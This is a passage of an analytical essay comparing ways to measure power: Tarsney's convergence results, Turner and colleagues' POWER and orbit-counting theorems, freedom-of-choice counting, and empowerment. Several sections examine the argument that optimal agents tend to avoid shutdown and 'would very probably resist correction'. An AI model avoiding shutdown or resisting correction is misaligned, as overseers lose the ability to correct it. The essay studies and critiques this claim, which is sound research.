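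Both proofs depend on the step about equal likelihood, which is sound for some relabellings but not all. It works when two labels swap places. Making the same swap in an agent's goal turns an agent who prefers the original menu into one who prefers the copy, and repeating the swap restores the first agent, so the two groups match one to one. The step can fail when three labels rotate, because rotating them a second time does not undo the first rotation.

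Three fixed draws show the difference:

| | Office 1 | Office 2 | Office 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw P | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Draw Q | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Draw R | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

R is P with the office labels rearranged. Suppose everyone dislikes one of the three offices and is content with the other two, with each office disliked by a third of people. P gives a lower chance than R of the second office and of the third, so two thirds of these people prefer P. If instead everyone wants only one office, again split equally, two thirds prefer R. These shares barely change if we add a few agents with every other kind of goal, as regularity requires, or slightly widen R's menu so that P's relabelled copy lies in its interior. Propositions 3 and 4 are therefore false as Tarsney states them, though both hold for relabellings that restore the original labels when applied twice.

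Even with this repair, permuted inclusion isn't a proper ranking, because it isn't transitive. Suppose exchanging two labels turns P into Q, and exchanging another two turns Q into R. Under any symmetric distribution, a random agent is equally likely to choose P or Q, and equally likely to choose Q or R. But the odds between P and R can be two to one in either direction, so the three can't all be ranked as equally powerful. Relations that require one menu to contain the other without relabeling don't have this problem.

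### Limiting the goals instead

Economists who study freedom of choice have extended inclusion differently, by restricting the goals that count. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested in 1982 that a choice adds little if every reasonable person would be indifferent between the alternatives. James Foster's 2010 survey, *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, defines one menu as offering at least as much *effective freedom* as another if, for every preference in an admissible set, the first contains something at least as good as everything on the second. Foster and the other economists discussed here work with menus of sure outcomes.

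In Foster's example, a film fan called Kamala has two moods. In one she wants dance scenes and no fights, and in the other she wants fights and no dancing. In her dancing mood she ranks four films *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* from best to worst, and in her fighting mood she reverses the order. A menu of *w* and *z* offers more effective freedom than a menu of *x* and *y* because it contains her favourite of the four films in each mood. This holds even though neither menu contains the other, and it doesn't depend on how often she is in each mood.

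Having both *w* and *z* protects Kamala only if she knows her mood before she picks a film. Amartya Sen's stricter version, which Foster discusses, suits the case where she has to pick first. It requires one menu to have a single option that is at least as good as everything on the other under all admissible preferences, so it leaves Kamala's two menus unranked.

The number of pairs that effective freedom can rank depends on which preferences are admissible. If only one preference is admissible, the ranking is complete and follows that preference. If every possible preference is admissible, it ranks two positions only when one offers everything the other does. So someone has to choose which preferences to admit. Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, use the preferences that a reasonable person might have. One reason not to use a person's actual preferences is that people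 can adapt to their constraints. For example, a woman who has learned to want only the jobs open to her is not freer as a result.

But the ranking then depends heavily on which goals count as reasonable. If a reasonable person might want to keep bees, the city and the village that Ines was considering are unranked, however rare beekeepers are. The admissible set is in effect a privileged set of goals, though the goals in it are unweighted.

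Choosing which goals count requires less agreement than assigning them weights. Two people can agree that a goal counts but disagree about how much, and their disagreement won't affect the ranking. Adding goals is also safer than changing weights, because a new goal can make a ranked pair unranked but can't reverse its order. Reversing the order requires dropping goals that favour the higher menu and adding goals that favour the lower one. The weakness of this method is that one eccentric goal can block a comparison on which all the others agree.

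### Why a complete ranking fails

Inclusion and its extensions all leave some pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney's Proposition 5 limits any attempt to fill these gaps. It states that no complete ranking of positions can be weakly convergent while its strict comparisons are strictly convergent. The proof uses the choice between vetoing one office and boosting another.

In one possible population, 999 people in every thousand would be content in any office except one, and each office is equally often the unwelcome one. To satisfy regularity, the remaining person has scores drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. This population meets all three of Tarsney's conditions, and at least 99.9% of it chooses the veto. A second population differs only in that those 999 people each want one office and nothing else, and at least 99.9% of it chooses the boost. A complete ranking must place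 the veto at least as high as the boost or the boost at least as high as the veto. Either way, one of the two populations nearly always chooses the position that, according to the ranking, should be no more popular than the other. Ranking the positions equally doesn't help, because a random agent would then have to be equally likely to choose either one in both populations.

Draws P and R prove the same thing more simply, because the agent has nothing left to decide after picking a position. P gives better odds to people who dislike one office, and R gives better odds to people who want only one.

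Any numerical measure of power yields a complete ranking, so the proposition applies to measures too. Tarsney considers a measure that seems quite reasonable, which takes the highest probability with which the agent can make the result fall in a given set of outcomes and averages it over all such sets. With five offices, it gives the boost about 0.63 and the veto about 0.62. Yet people who would be content anywhere except one office nearly always choose the veto.

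The difficulty also arises for people who are neither very easy nor very hard to please. Tarsney adds that someone who scores all but a few outcomes about the same mainly wants influence over those few. Someone whose scores cluster near 0 and near 1 wants an outcome from the upper cluster and doesn't much care which. A ranking that suits one of these agents may not suit the other.

Proposition 5 depends on requiring success under every distribution in the family. Anyone who adds information about how agents' satisfaction is spread can rank more pairs. The proposition also doesn't undermine the comparisons that inclusion supports.

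### Near-absolute power and ordinary choices

Tarsney's reply to his own negative result concerns agents who could get almost anything they wanted. No position serves any goal better than absolute power does. Since a small change in the available options changes expected scores only slightly, being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty should be nearly as attractive as absolute power.

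This is largely right, but the full guarantee does not extend to near-absolute power. Suppose Ines can give any office a 97% chance, with 1% left for each of the others. If she wants only one office, she does far better than with the boost. If she would be content anywhere except one, she succeeds with probability 0.99, whereas the veto makes success certain. In a population where everyone had preferences of this second kind, people would nearly always choose the veto. So for any fixed level of power short of absolute, there are symmetric distributions under which most agents would rather have something else. But for any one fixed distribution, such exceptions become rarer as power approaches the absolute.

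A stronger reason to expect agents to want near-absolute power is that they can lose very little by having it. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ines is never more than 0.03 worse off with her 97% control than in any other position, and she may be much better off. This is compatible with Tarsney's claim that such power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would lose a lot by seeking it.

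Whether real agents face such choices depends on what one counts as an outcome. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings by speaking up, so they all have absolute power over the order at once. Nobody comes close to absolute power over outcomes that other people care about and will resist.

Inclusion is also rare outside small examples because most choices involve trade-offs. Tarsney acknowledges that real options will "rarely if ever" rank by inclusion or interiority. A better-paid job, for example, usually takes more hours, so it removes some of the free afternoons the old job allowed. Even a gift of money satisfies inclusion only if the recipient can decline it without offending anyone, and such conditions become harder to meet as outcomes are described in more detail. Tarsney replies that good theories often start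 from idealisations. Good's theorem is informative although information is hardly ever free, and results about infinitely repeated games are informative although no real game lasts forever.

The comparison with Good's theorem is fair, but the theorem is useful in practice because people can often estimate the cost of information and weigh it against the benefit. Gaining power often means losing some options, and how much that loss matters depends on the goal. Inclusion alone cannot determine whether a gain in money makes up for a loss of free time.

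Agents may also object to the act of gaining power. Tarsney notes that if an agent could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to some kinds of action, nobody could be certain it would take the larger menu, so absolute convergence fails. He thinks the weaker grades of convergence might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's basic preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

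Thorstad observes that very few people seek power over the whole world, and that most people would find it unappealing even if they thought they could get it. This does not refute the claim that absolute power is best for every goal, because a world ruler doesn't have absolute power in Tarsney's sense. For example, a world ruler would find it hard to have the quiet, private life that many people want. Tarsney himself lists a private life among the things that seeking power may rule out. He concludes that the convergence results may predict relatively little in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest cannot hope for anything close to absolute power.

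## Counting permutations of goals instead of choosing a distribution

Turner and colleagues study choices in which an agent gives up some options to gain others. Inclusion alone can't rank these choices. In their main example, an agent comes to a fork and, whichever path it takes, loses the options on the others. They argue that the path with more options is better for most goals. They try to define "most" by counting rearrangements of a goal's scores, so that the claim holds whatever distribution over goals one starts from. But they begin with a measure of power that needs a distribution.

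### POWER, term by term

The setting is a *Markov decision process*, a model of a world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A goal is a reward function *R* that gives each state a score, which the agent collects when it visits that state. A score collected *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. Scores beyond the next step matter little when γ is near 0, and the agent becomes very patient as γ approaches 1.

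Write *V*(*R*, *s*) for the highest expected total, after discounting, that an agent with goal *R* can collect if it starts in state *s*. Then

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × 𝔼[*V*(*R*, *s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The symbol 𝔼 means the average over goals drawn from a chosen distribution, so the formula gives the agent's average success with two adjustments. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the score of the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does next. Later scores have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), or 9 when γ is 0.9. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes these weights add up to 1. Otherwise, the totals would usually grow without limit as the agent became more patient.

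POWER is therefore an average score per step. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, a POWER of 0.6 means that an optimal agent that starts in *s* with a goal drawn from the distribution can expect an average score of 0.6, with later steps weighted less.

### Three states under an even distribution

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a world of eight states. From the starting state, the agent can move to a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or go left or right. Each direction leads through a connecting state to a pair of states. In the left pair, L1 and L2, the agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but its only move from L2 is back to L1. In the right pair, R1 and R2, it can stay in either state or move freely between them.

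Suppose each state's score is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From shutdown the agent has only one future, with an average score of 1/2. From R1 it can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher score, and the higher of two such draws averages 2/3.

For L1, let *a* be its score and *b* the score of L2. If *a* is higher, the agent stays at L1 and averages *a*. If *b* is higher, it does best to alternate, collecting *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, ..., which averages (*b* + γ*a*)/(1 + γ). In both cases its average is (max(*a*, *b*) + γ*a*)/(1 + γ). Since max(*a*, *b*) averages 2/3 and *a* averages 1/2, this gives the formula in the table.

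| Starting state | Best the agent can do | POWER | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| L1 | Stay, or alternate with L2 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.611 | 0.588 |
| R1 | Stay, or move to R2 and stay | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

An agent that cares only about the next step has two choices from each of L1 and R1, so the two states have almost the same POWER when γ is near 0. A more patient agent is also affected by being unable to stay in L2, so L1's POWER falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

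This order does not depend on the even spread. If the scores were drawn independently from any other distribution, the same one for every state, R1 would still have at least as much POWER as L1, and L1 at least as much as shutdown, because the higher of two draws can't average less than a single draw.

The order does require the distribution to treat the states alike. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution puts all its weight on the goal under which shutdown is worth 1 and every other state 0, shutdown has a POWER of 1, the most of any state. L1 and R1 then have a POWER of 0, since the agent can't reach shutdown from either. A less extreme distribution can also put shutdown first. If a share *p* of the weight goes to that goal and the rest stays evenly spread, shutdown has a POWER of *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 and R1 has 2(1 − *p*)/3, so shutdown overtakes R1 when *p* exceeds 1/7.

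### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

To avoid choosing between such distributions, Turner and colleagues group goals into *orbits*. A goal's orbit is the set of all goals made by reshuffling its scores among the states. A goal that gives the eight states eight different scores has an orbit of 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 goals. The goal that gives shutdown a score of 1 and every other state 0 has an orbit of eight, one for each state that could get the 1. Every goal belongs to exactly one orbit, so orbits divide the infinite space of goals into finite groups whose members can be counted.

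A distribution over goals also has an orbit, which is the set of distributions you can get by reshuffling every goal in it in the same way. The orbit of the distribution concentrated on the shutdown goal has eight members, each concentrated on the goal for a different state. If every state's score is an independent draw from the same distribution, reshuffling leaves the distribution over goals unchanged, so its orbit has one member.

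On their definition, one position has at least as much POWER as another *for most distributions* if, in every orbit, at least as many members give the first position strictly more POWER as give it strictly less. Members that give the two positions equal POWER aren't counted.

This "most" is weaker than the everyday word, because an equal split satisfies it. Consider the eight goals that each score a single state 1. Two of them favour L1 over R1 (the ones for L1 and L2), two favour R1 over L1 (the ones for R1 and R2), and the other four give neither state any value, so R1 only ties with L1 in this orbit. The definition is also stronger than the everyday word in one respect, since a clear majority of all goals favouring R1 would not be enough if more goals favoured L1 in even one orbit.

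### The swapping argument

Turner and colleagues prove that R1 has at least as much POWER as L1 for most distributions. The proof needs only one fact about the world, which is that R1 offers a copy of every option available from L1. From L1, the agent can stay or alternate between L1 and L2. Replacing L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns these options into staying in R1 and alternating between R1 and R2, both of which are possible. From R1, the agent can also move to R2 and stay there, an option with no counterpart from L1.

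Now take any distribution that gives L1 more POWER than R1, and swap the scores of L1 with those of R1, and the scores of L2 with those of R2, in every goal. Then

R1 after the swap ≥ L1 before the swap > R1 before the swap ≥ L1 after the swap

The first inequality holds because, after the swap, an agent in R1 can collect at least as much as an agent in L1 could before. The strict inequality in the middle is our assumption about the original distribution. The last inequality follows from the same reasoning as the first, applied in reverse, since swapping again restores the original scores. So the swapped distribution gives R1 more POWER than L1.

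The swap never turns two different distributions into the same one, so each member of an orbit that favours L1 has its own partner that favours R1. The members favouring L1 therefore can't outnumber those favouring R1.

Of the 28 goals that score two of the eight states 1 and the rest 0, nine favour L1, eleven favour R1 and eight produce a tie. Swapping pairs each of the nine with a different one of the eleven. The two left over each score L2 and one of the right-hand states 1. Under these goals, an agent in R1 can stay in a state worth 1, while an agent in L1 can visit one only every other step.

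Turner and colleagues' general result, Proposition 6.6, covers any two states where one offers a relabelled copy of everything worth doing from the other. Plans that are never strictly the best for any goal don't count as worth doing. If the state with the copy also offers something worth doing that has no counterpart in the other, the relation does not hold in reverse. The last inequality needs a swap that undoes itself, so Turner and colleagues include that requirement in their definition of a copy. Tarsney's permuted relations lack this requirement but otherwise rest on the same idea.

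### From POWER to choices

Going to the state with more POWER isn't always optimal for more goals, as the patient agent's choice between north and north-east showed. Turner and colleagues therefore prove separate results about which action is optimal.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions at a fork, *a* and *b*, where *b* leads to a relabelled copy of every future that *a* leads to. For most distributions, *b* leads to at least as much POWER as *a*, provided the agent cannot return to the fork after taking *a*. For most distributions, *b* is also at least as likely to be optimal, provided the two actions are the only ways from the fork into the states beyond them. In the eight-state world, these conditions hold when *a* is going left and *b* is going right.

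The proposition applies at every discount rate, but only if the futures match step for step. If the path to the right were one step longer than the path to the left, there would be no copy, because the same states would occur at different times. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetries it needs are hard to satisfy.

Their Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem by considering only agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. How long such an agent takes to reach a state doesn't matter, only how it divides its time between states in the long run. Suppose one set of long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither shares any states with the other patterns worth considering. Then for most distributions the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal pattern.

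One corollary is that if the agent could settle in at least one state other than shutdown, then for most distributions settling outside shutdown is at least as likely to be optimal as settling in it. The corollary doesn't rule out passing through an ordinary state, such as a robot crossing the middle of a room, because the agent can leave again. An agent can't leave shutdown, however, so it can settle elsewhere only if it never enters. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which the player's character dies if a ghost catches it. If going left means immediate death and thousands of final patterns are available in other directions, most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

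"Most" here guarantees only half of each orbit, which seems too little when there are thousands of alternatives to shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the result. If there are *n* suitable swaps that each turn a goal favouring the smaller set into a distinct goal favouring the larger, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many goals favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The larger set is also no worse for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in the orbit. In the eight-state world, an agent can stay for good in L1, R1 or R2 as well as in shutdown, which gives three swaps. At least three quarters of the goals in every orbit therefore have an optimal pattern that avoids shutdown.

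### Three fruits and six rankings

Suppose Ines has time to visit one of two market stalls. The first sells only cherries, and the second sells apples and bananas. She will buy one piece of fruit and scores the three fruits 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Turner and Tadepalli use the same scores for a simplified Pac-Man with three endings. The table lists all six possible orders, which make up the orbit, with two ways of weighting them.

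| Cherries, apples, bananas | Better stall | Equal weights | Cherry season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Cherries | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 10, 0, 5 | Cherries | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 5, 10, 0 | Apples and bananas | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 0, 10, 5 | Apples and bananas | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 5, 0, 10 | Apples and bananas | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 0, 5, 10 | Apples and bananas | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Four of the six rankings put the best fruit at the stall with apples and bananas. Each ranking that puts cherries first can be turned into two that favour that stall, one by swapping the scores of cherries and apples and the other by swapping the scores of cherries and bananas.

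The same kind of count works for people who don't choose the best option. If Ines bought the fruit she liked least, she would go to the two-fruit stall in four of the six cases. If she instead picked at random among the fruits that score at least 3, she would be sure to go there in the two cases where it has both acceptable fruits. In the other four, each stall has one and she is equally likely to visit either, so she is never more likely to visit the cherry stall. Turner and Tadepalli prove something similar for any procedure that depends only on the options' expected scores, so that swapping the scores also swaps the choice. This excludes someone who always buys cherries, whatever the scores.

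None of this shows that Ines is more likely to prefer the two-fruit stall. Suppose the scores, stalls and list of rankings stay the same, but it is cherry season, so the two rankings with cherries on top have a probability of 1/3 each and the other four have 1/12 each. The cherry stall is now better with probability 2/3, the reverse of the equal count. It also has the higher average score, 7.5 against about 6.7 for the two-fruit stall. With equal weights, the averages were 5 and about 8.3.

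Unequal weights can also strengthen the conclusion. The simplified Pac-Man can end in death, a cherry or an apple, and an equal count assigns a third of the orbit to goals for which death is best. Most people would think that share far too high for any player they are likely to meet, so the equal count probably understates how often survival is the better choice.

### What equal counting assumes

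Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that by saying "most" they have "endowed each orbit with the counting measure", which gives every member the same weight. They add that in practice people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

Their results hold for every starting distribution, but this does not remove the difficulty, because they only compare how many reshuffled versions of that distribution favour each option. Suppose we start from the distribution concentrated on the shutdown goal, under which R1 does not have more POWER than shutdown. The theorem implies only that R1 comes out ahead under at least as many of the distribution's eight reshuffled versions as shutdown does. In fact, two versions favour R1 and one favours shutdown. Someone who believes in the original version learns little from this, unless she has reason to think she might have mixed up the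 states.

The results apply directly to the distributions that Tarsney calls symmetric, which stay the same when the goals are permuted. Such a distribution gives equal weight to all members of any one orbit, but it may divide its weight between orbits in any way. So if at least as many goals favour one path as another in every orbit, the first path is at least as likely to be the better one under every symmetric distribution. The converse also holds, because spreading all the weight evenly over any single orbit gives a symmetric distribution. Counting permutations of goals is therefore equivalent to assuming a symmetric distribution without specifying which one.

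Counting within each orbit improves on choosing one distribution, where spreading goals evenly over a film's score or over its square gave different answers. Squaring all the scores moves a goal to another orbit, but the theorems hold in every orbit, so the verdict can't change. For the same reason, it doesn't matter how much weight each orbit gets.

But symmetry is still a substantial claim about goals. It implies that every outcome is equally likely to be the one an agent wants most. That may be acceptable as a principle of fairness, but when we make predictions, we usually know that agents are more likely to want some outcomes than others.

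Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under their conditions. This relies on treating the members of an orbit as equally likely when we have no reason to prefer any of them. They add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they suspect that designers may find it hard to specify one of the harmless members of an orbit. In the abstract of his dissertation, Turner (2022) goes further, moving from the result that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation to the suggestion that an agent "would very probably resist correction". The step from "most" to "very probably" requires a large majority in each orbit, which Turner and Tadepalli's multiple swaps can supply. It also requires roughly equal weights within the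 orbit, and no theorem about permutations can establish that.

Restricting the list of goals has the same effect as changing the weights. Suppose everyone at the market prefers cherries to bananas, so only three of the six rankings are possible. Cherries come first in two of them, and the majority now favours the cherry stall. Turner and Tadepalli allow for restricted lists, but their theorem requires the swapped goals to stay on the list, and here some do not. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) keeps the same condition when it applies the idea to trained systems, a harder case than an agent with a known list of possible goals.

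### Comparisons in pairs

Even with equal weights inside every orbit, many pairs of positions stay unranked, because having more options is not enough by itself to make a position rank higher. Suppose the second stall sells only two sealed boxes. One box has a 3/4 chance of containing an apple and otherwise contains a banana, and the other has these chances reversed. This stall has two options and the cherry stall has one, but neither box is a relabelled copy of getting cherries for certain. Of the three goals that value only one fruit, two are better served by the boxes. Of the three goals that value every fruit except one equally, two are better served by the cherries, since both boxes might contain the excluded fruit unless it is cherries. The majority differs between the two orbits, so neither stall is better for most goals in the required sense.

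For the same reason, the method can't rank the veto against the boost over Ines's four offices. Reshuffling never turns a hard-to-please agent's goal into an easy-to-please agent's, so the method can't settle how much weight each kind should get. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that irregular chance events in the environment make exact copies hard to find, and hope for later results about sets of options that are almost similar.

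Even when pairs can be compared, the comparisons don't always combine into a ranking. Turner and colleagues note that shutdown has no more POWER than L1 for most distributions, and L1 has no more than R1 for most distributions, but that both comparisons may not hold together for most distributions, because those that support one may not support the other.

The three fixed draws P, Q and R, which made Tarsney's permuted inclusion intransitive, also make comparison by orbits intransitive. P is level with Q in every orbit, and Q with R, but P ranks above R in some orbits and below it in others. No assignment of numbers to positions can reproduce these comparisons.

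Turner and Tadepalli accordingly prove only what they call limited transitivity. If one position is better than another for most goals, this remains true when we replace the better position with one that does at least as well for every goal, or the worse position with one that does no better for any goal. A chain of comparisons can therefore include one that holds only for most goals, as long as all the others hold for every goal.

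## Measuring the range of outcomes without mentioning goals

Orbits and admissible sets both start from goals and then try to avoid weighting them. Another approach leaves goals out and treats power as depending only on how much an agent can bring about. On this view, a key that opens ten doors gives its holder more power than a key that opens two, whichever rooms she wants to enter.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

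The best-known result of this kind in economics concerns menus of sure outcomes. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank such menus by the freedom they offer. Ryan's lecture slides, *Freedom* (2012), lay out the usual framework. It starts with a finite set of options, treats every non-empty subset as a possible menu, and uses axioms to restrict the relation "offers at least as much freedom as". Ryan adds that taking the set of options as given ignores "negative freedoms", roughly the absence of interference by other people.

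Pattanaik and Xu assume that the relation is transitive and satisfies three axioms:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: any two menus with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- *Strict monotonicity*: a menu of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- *Independence*: if an option is on neither of two menus, adding it to both doesn't change how they compare.

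Only one ranking satisfies all three, and it orders menus by what Pattanaik and Xu call the "naive principle" of counting the options.

Ines's Sunday can illustrate the proof. Suppose sailing is now certain on the coast, so the coast offers a swim or a sail, and town still offers a concert, a film or chess. By the first axiom, a menu with only the concert offers as much freedom as a menu with only the swim. Adding the film to both keeps them equal, so concert and film offer as much freedom as swim and film. Likewise, the film alone offers as much freedom as the sail alone, and adding the swim to both shows that swim and film offer as much as swim and sail. So concert and film offer as much freedom as the whole coast menu. By the second axiom, concert and chess offer more freedom than the concert alone, and adding the film to both shows that the full town menu offers more than concert and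 film. Town therefore offers more freedom than the coast.

The general argument has the same two parts. Any menu can be turned into any other of the same size by replacing one option at a time, and the first and third axioms ensure that no replacement changes the amount of freedom. A longer menu contains a menu of the shorter length plus at least one more option, so the second and third axioms make the longer menu strictly better. The proof doesn't assume that every pair of menus can be compared. The three axioms look modest, but together they rank every pair, including town and the coast, which inclusion alone does not rank.

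Critics doubt the first and third axioms. The first, indifference between no-choice situations, implies that a guaranteed concert offers as much freedom as a guaranteed night in a police cell. The third, independence, implies that adding a red bus increases freedom as much when the menu contains a blue bus as when it contains a train.

### Control as information

Counting helps little when results are uncertain. Ines has four choices when she can veto an office and four when she can boost one, but she would also have four if she faced four buttons that all started the same plain draw. *Empowerment*, a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, points out that different actions can have the same result and that one action can have different results.

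Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a utility function that would suit any animal or robot, so it could not refer to a particular task. Sugar is good for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they argue that all three bring more options. They also cite the board game Othello, in which players with more available moves do better on average, other things equal.

Their measure treats acting as sending a message to one's own future. Let *A* be the agent's action and *S*′ the state that follows. The *entropy* H(*S*′) is the uncertainty about that state in bits, so it is 1 for a fair coin and 3 for eight equally likely states. Knowing the action usually reduces this uncertainty, and the amount of the reduction is the *mutual information* between action and state. *Empowerment* is the largest value that this can take, whatever the probabilities *p* with which the agent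 picks its actions:

empowerment = max over *p* of [H(*S*′) − H(*S*′ | *A*)]

Engineers call this quantity the *capacity* of the channel from actions to later states. It is zero when the agent's choice makes no difference to the later state. The agent's *n*-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a planned sequence of *n* actions to the state after the last one.

Suppose an agent can reach any of eight states with certainty. If it picks them with equal probability, the later state has an entropy of 3 bits, and knowing the action removes all of this uncertainty. The agent's empowerment is therefore 3 bits, and would be the same with twenty actions that together lead to the same eight states. When every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so it ranks positions exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem does.

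Now suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and each button delivers the other drink with probability 0.1. If Ines presses the two equally often, the drink has an entropy of 1 bit. Once one knows the button, the uncertainty that remains is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Her empowerment is about 0.53 bits, which she reaches only by pressing the buttons equally often. The one-in-ten error rate removes nearly half of the full bit. If the machine instead delivered nothing one time in ten, her empowerment would be 0.9 bits. Someone who only wants tea gets it nine times in ten from either machine. The second machine scores higher because its failures don't mislead anyone inferring from the result which button she pressed.

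Klyubin and colleagues measure what the agent later senses, while many later writers use the state of the world. Klyubin and colleagues accept that their measure gives no weight to control a person never perceives, such as making one particular neuron fire. They also accept that an animal living in total darkness gains empowerment if it can produce a flash of light and see it, whether or not the flash is useful "in the common sense of the word".

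### The objections of Turner and colleagues

Turner and colleagues, whose own measure averages success over goals, argue that empowerment misjudges how much control an agent has over its future. They first object that the choice of how many steps *n* to look ahead is arbitrary and ignores how patient the agent is. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether *n* is odd or even. The same thing happens in a road network where four roads lead from a hub to four villages and each village's only road leads back. A traveller who starts at the hub and keeps moving has 2 bits of empowerment when *n* is odd and none when *n* is even, so the value never settles as *n* increases.

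Their other example has two positions with equal empowerment at every horizon, although one allows more control. Suppose Ines chooses one of two places for lunch and then one of two places for dinner. In the first version, each lunch place is near only one dinner place, so lunch decides dinner. In the second, she can reach either dinner place from either lunch place. Her empowerment is 1 bit over lunch and 1 bit over dinner in both versions. But she has more control in the second, because she can always have both the lunch and the dinner she prefers.

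Turner and colleagues concede that measuring the channel from actions to whole sequences of states would fix this. Ines then has 1 bit in the first version and 2 in the second. The original definition already allows the fix, since Klyubin and colleagues say that any function of what happens after the action, including the whole sequence of sensor readings, can replace the final reading. The fix works, but the reason for making it is that people can care about lunch as well as dinner, so the choice of what to measure brings back a view about which goals matter.

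### The weights inside the count

Counting options involves a similar assumption, because it ranks menus of sure outcomes the same way as an average that weights certain goals equally. Suppose there is one goal for each of *n* possible outcomes, satisfied only by that outcome, and each goal has weight 1/*n*. The best score for a goal is 1 if its outcome is on the menu and 0 if it isn't, so the weighted average of the best scores for a menu with *k* options is *k*/*n*. Town scores 3/5 and the coast 2/5.

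With other weights, a menu's score is the total weight of the outcomes on it. If sailing has a weight of 1/2 and the other four outcomes have 1/8 each, the coast scores 5/8 and town 3/8. So someone who counts options is using an unstated weighting, because she ranks menus as if every outcome were equally worth being able to get.

One can find the place where it enters the theorem. Any ranking of menus by total weight satisfies strict monotonicity, provided all the weights are positive. It also satisfies independence, because a new option adds the same amount to both menus. Only indifference between no-choice situations requires the weights to be equal. (David Kreps's axioms, which lack this condition, lead to weights based on a person's uncertainty about her own future tastes.)

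Counting outcomes tacitly assumes only that no outcome is more likely to be wanted than another, which is weaker than assuming that everyone has a single-outcome goal. Suppose the distribution over goals is symmetric in Tarsney's sense, so that shuffling a goal's scores among the outcomes doesn't change how likely the goal is. The average best score on a menu of sure outcomes then depends only on the menu's length, and a longer menu never has a lower average. Its average is strictly higher if some agents have a single favourite outcome. All these distributions therefore agree with counting.

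This agreement ends when outcomes depend on chance, and a measure that never mentions goals must still rank one position above the other. With four offices, the veto gives Ines 2 − log₂ 3 ≈ 0.42 bits of empowerment, and the boost gives exactly half as much. The veto scores higher because an observer who sees where she is posted can rule out one veto for certain, but learns only that one boost is more likely than the others. Empowerment's ranking therefore matches the preferences of people who would be content anywhere except one office, but not those of people who want one office and nothing else. Its definition gives no reason to favor the first group's preferences.

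### Is equal counting a neutral default?

A defender of counting can reply that the equivalence proves little, because many quantities can be rewritten as averages. The length of a fence is also an average of sorts, with equal weight on every metre, yet we can measure a fence without a theory about which metres matter. Likewise, the number of things Ines can do is a fact about her position, and it doesn't depend on goals just because it can be restated in terms of them.

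This is a good defence of counting as a measure of range, but a weaker defence of it as a measure of power, if power is the ability to achieve goals. We need some reason to think that having more options gives more of that ability, and any such reason has to mention what the options are for. The flash in the dark, for example, gives the animal more control over what it sees, but it is hard to think of much that the animal could achieve as a result.

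Another reply accepts the equal weights and defends them as a neutral default. If we know nothing about what an agent wants, it would be arbitrary to treat one outcome as more important than another. This argument has some force for evaluation. For example, a town council deciding which paths to keep open may have good reason not to favour the walkers whose destinations it likes. The argument is weaker for prediction, as it was for orbits, because not knowing which outcomes people want isn't evidence that they want them equally often.

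Treating the four offices neutrally also doesn't show whether the veto or the boost gives more power. Anyone who says that equal weights are the right weights for judging power has proposed a privileged distribution, even if it is the least surprising one. They could instead call equal weights a convention, but then a different convention that reverses the ranking would be just as correct.

### Equal weights in an AI system's objective

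These questions now matter in practice because some researchers want AI systems to protect human power without first learning what people want. Turner and colleagues note earlier experiments in which agents that maximised a person's empowerment behaved helpfully and agents that minimised it behaved as adversaries. Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Their own measure brings goals back in. It takes a list of possible goals, squares the probability of attaining each one, and adds the squares without weighting them.

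They derive the sum from axioms much like Pattanaik and Xu's. Power must rise with success at any goal. If two positions allow the same success at some goal, that goal must not affect how the positions compare. Adding an unattainable goal to the list must not change power. Their neutrality axiom, which treats all goals alike, plays the same role as indifference between no-choice situations in the counting theorem. Without it, a sum could still follow, but each goal could have its own weight. When they add up power over successive moments, for example, they impose impatience instead of neutrality, so later moments get smaller weights.

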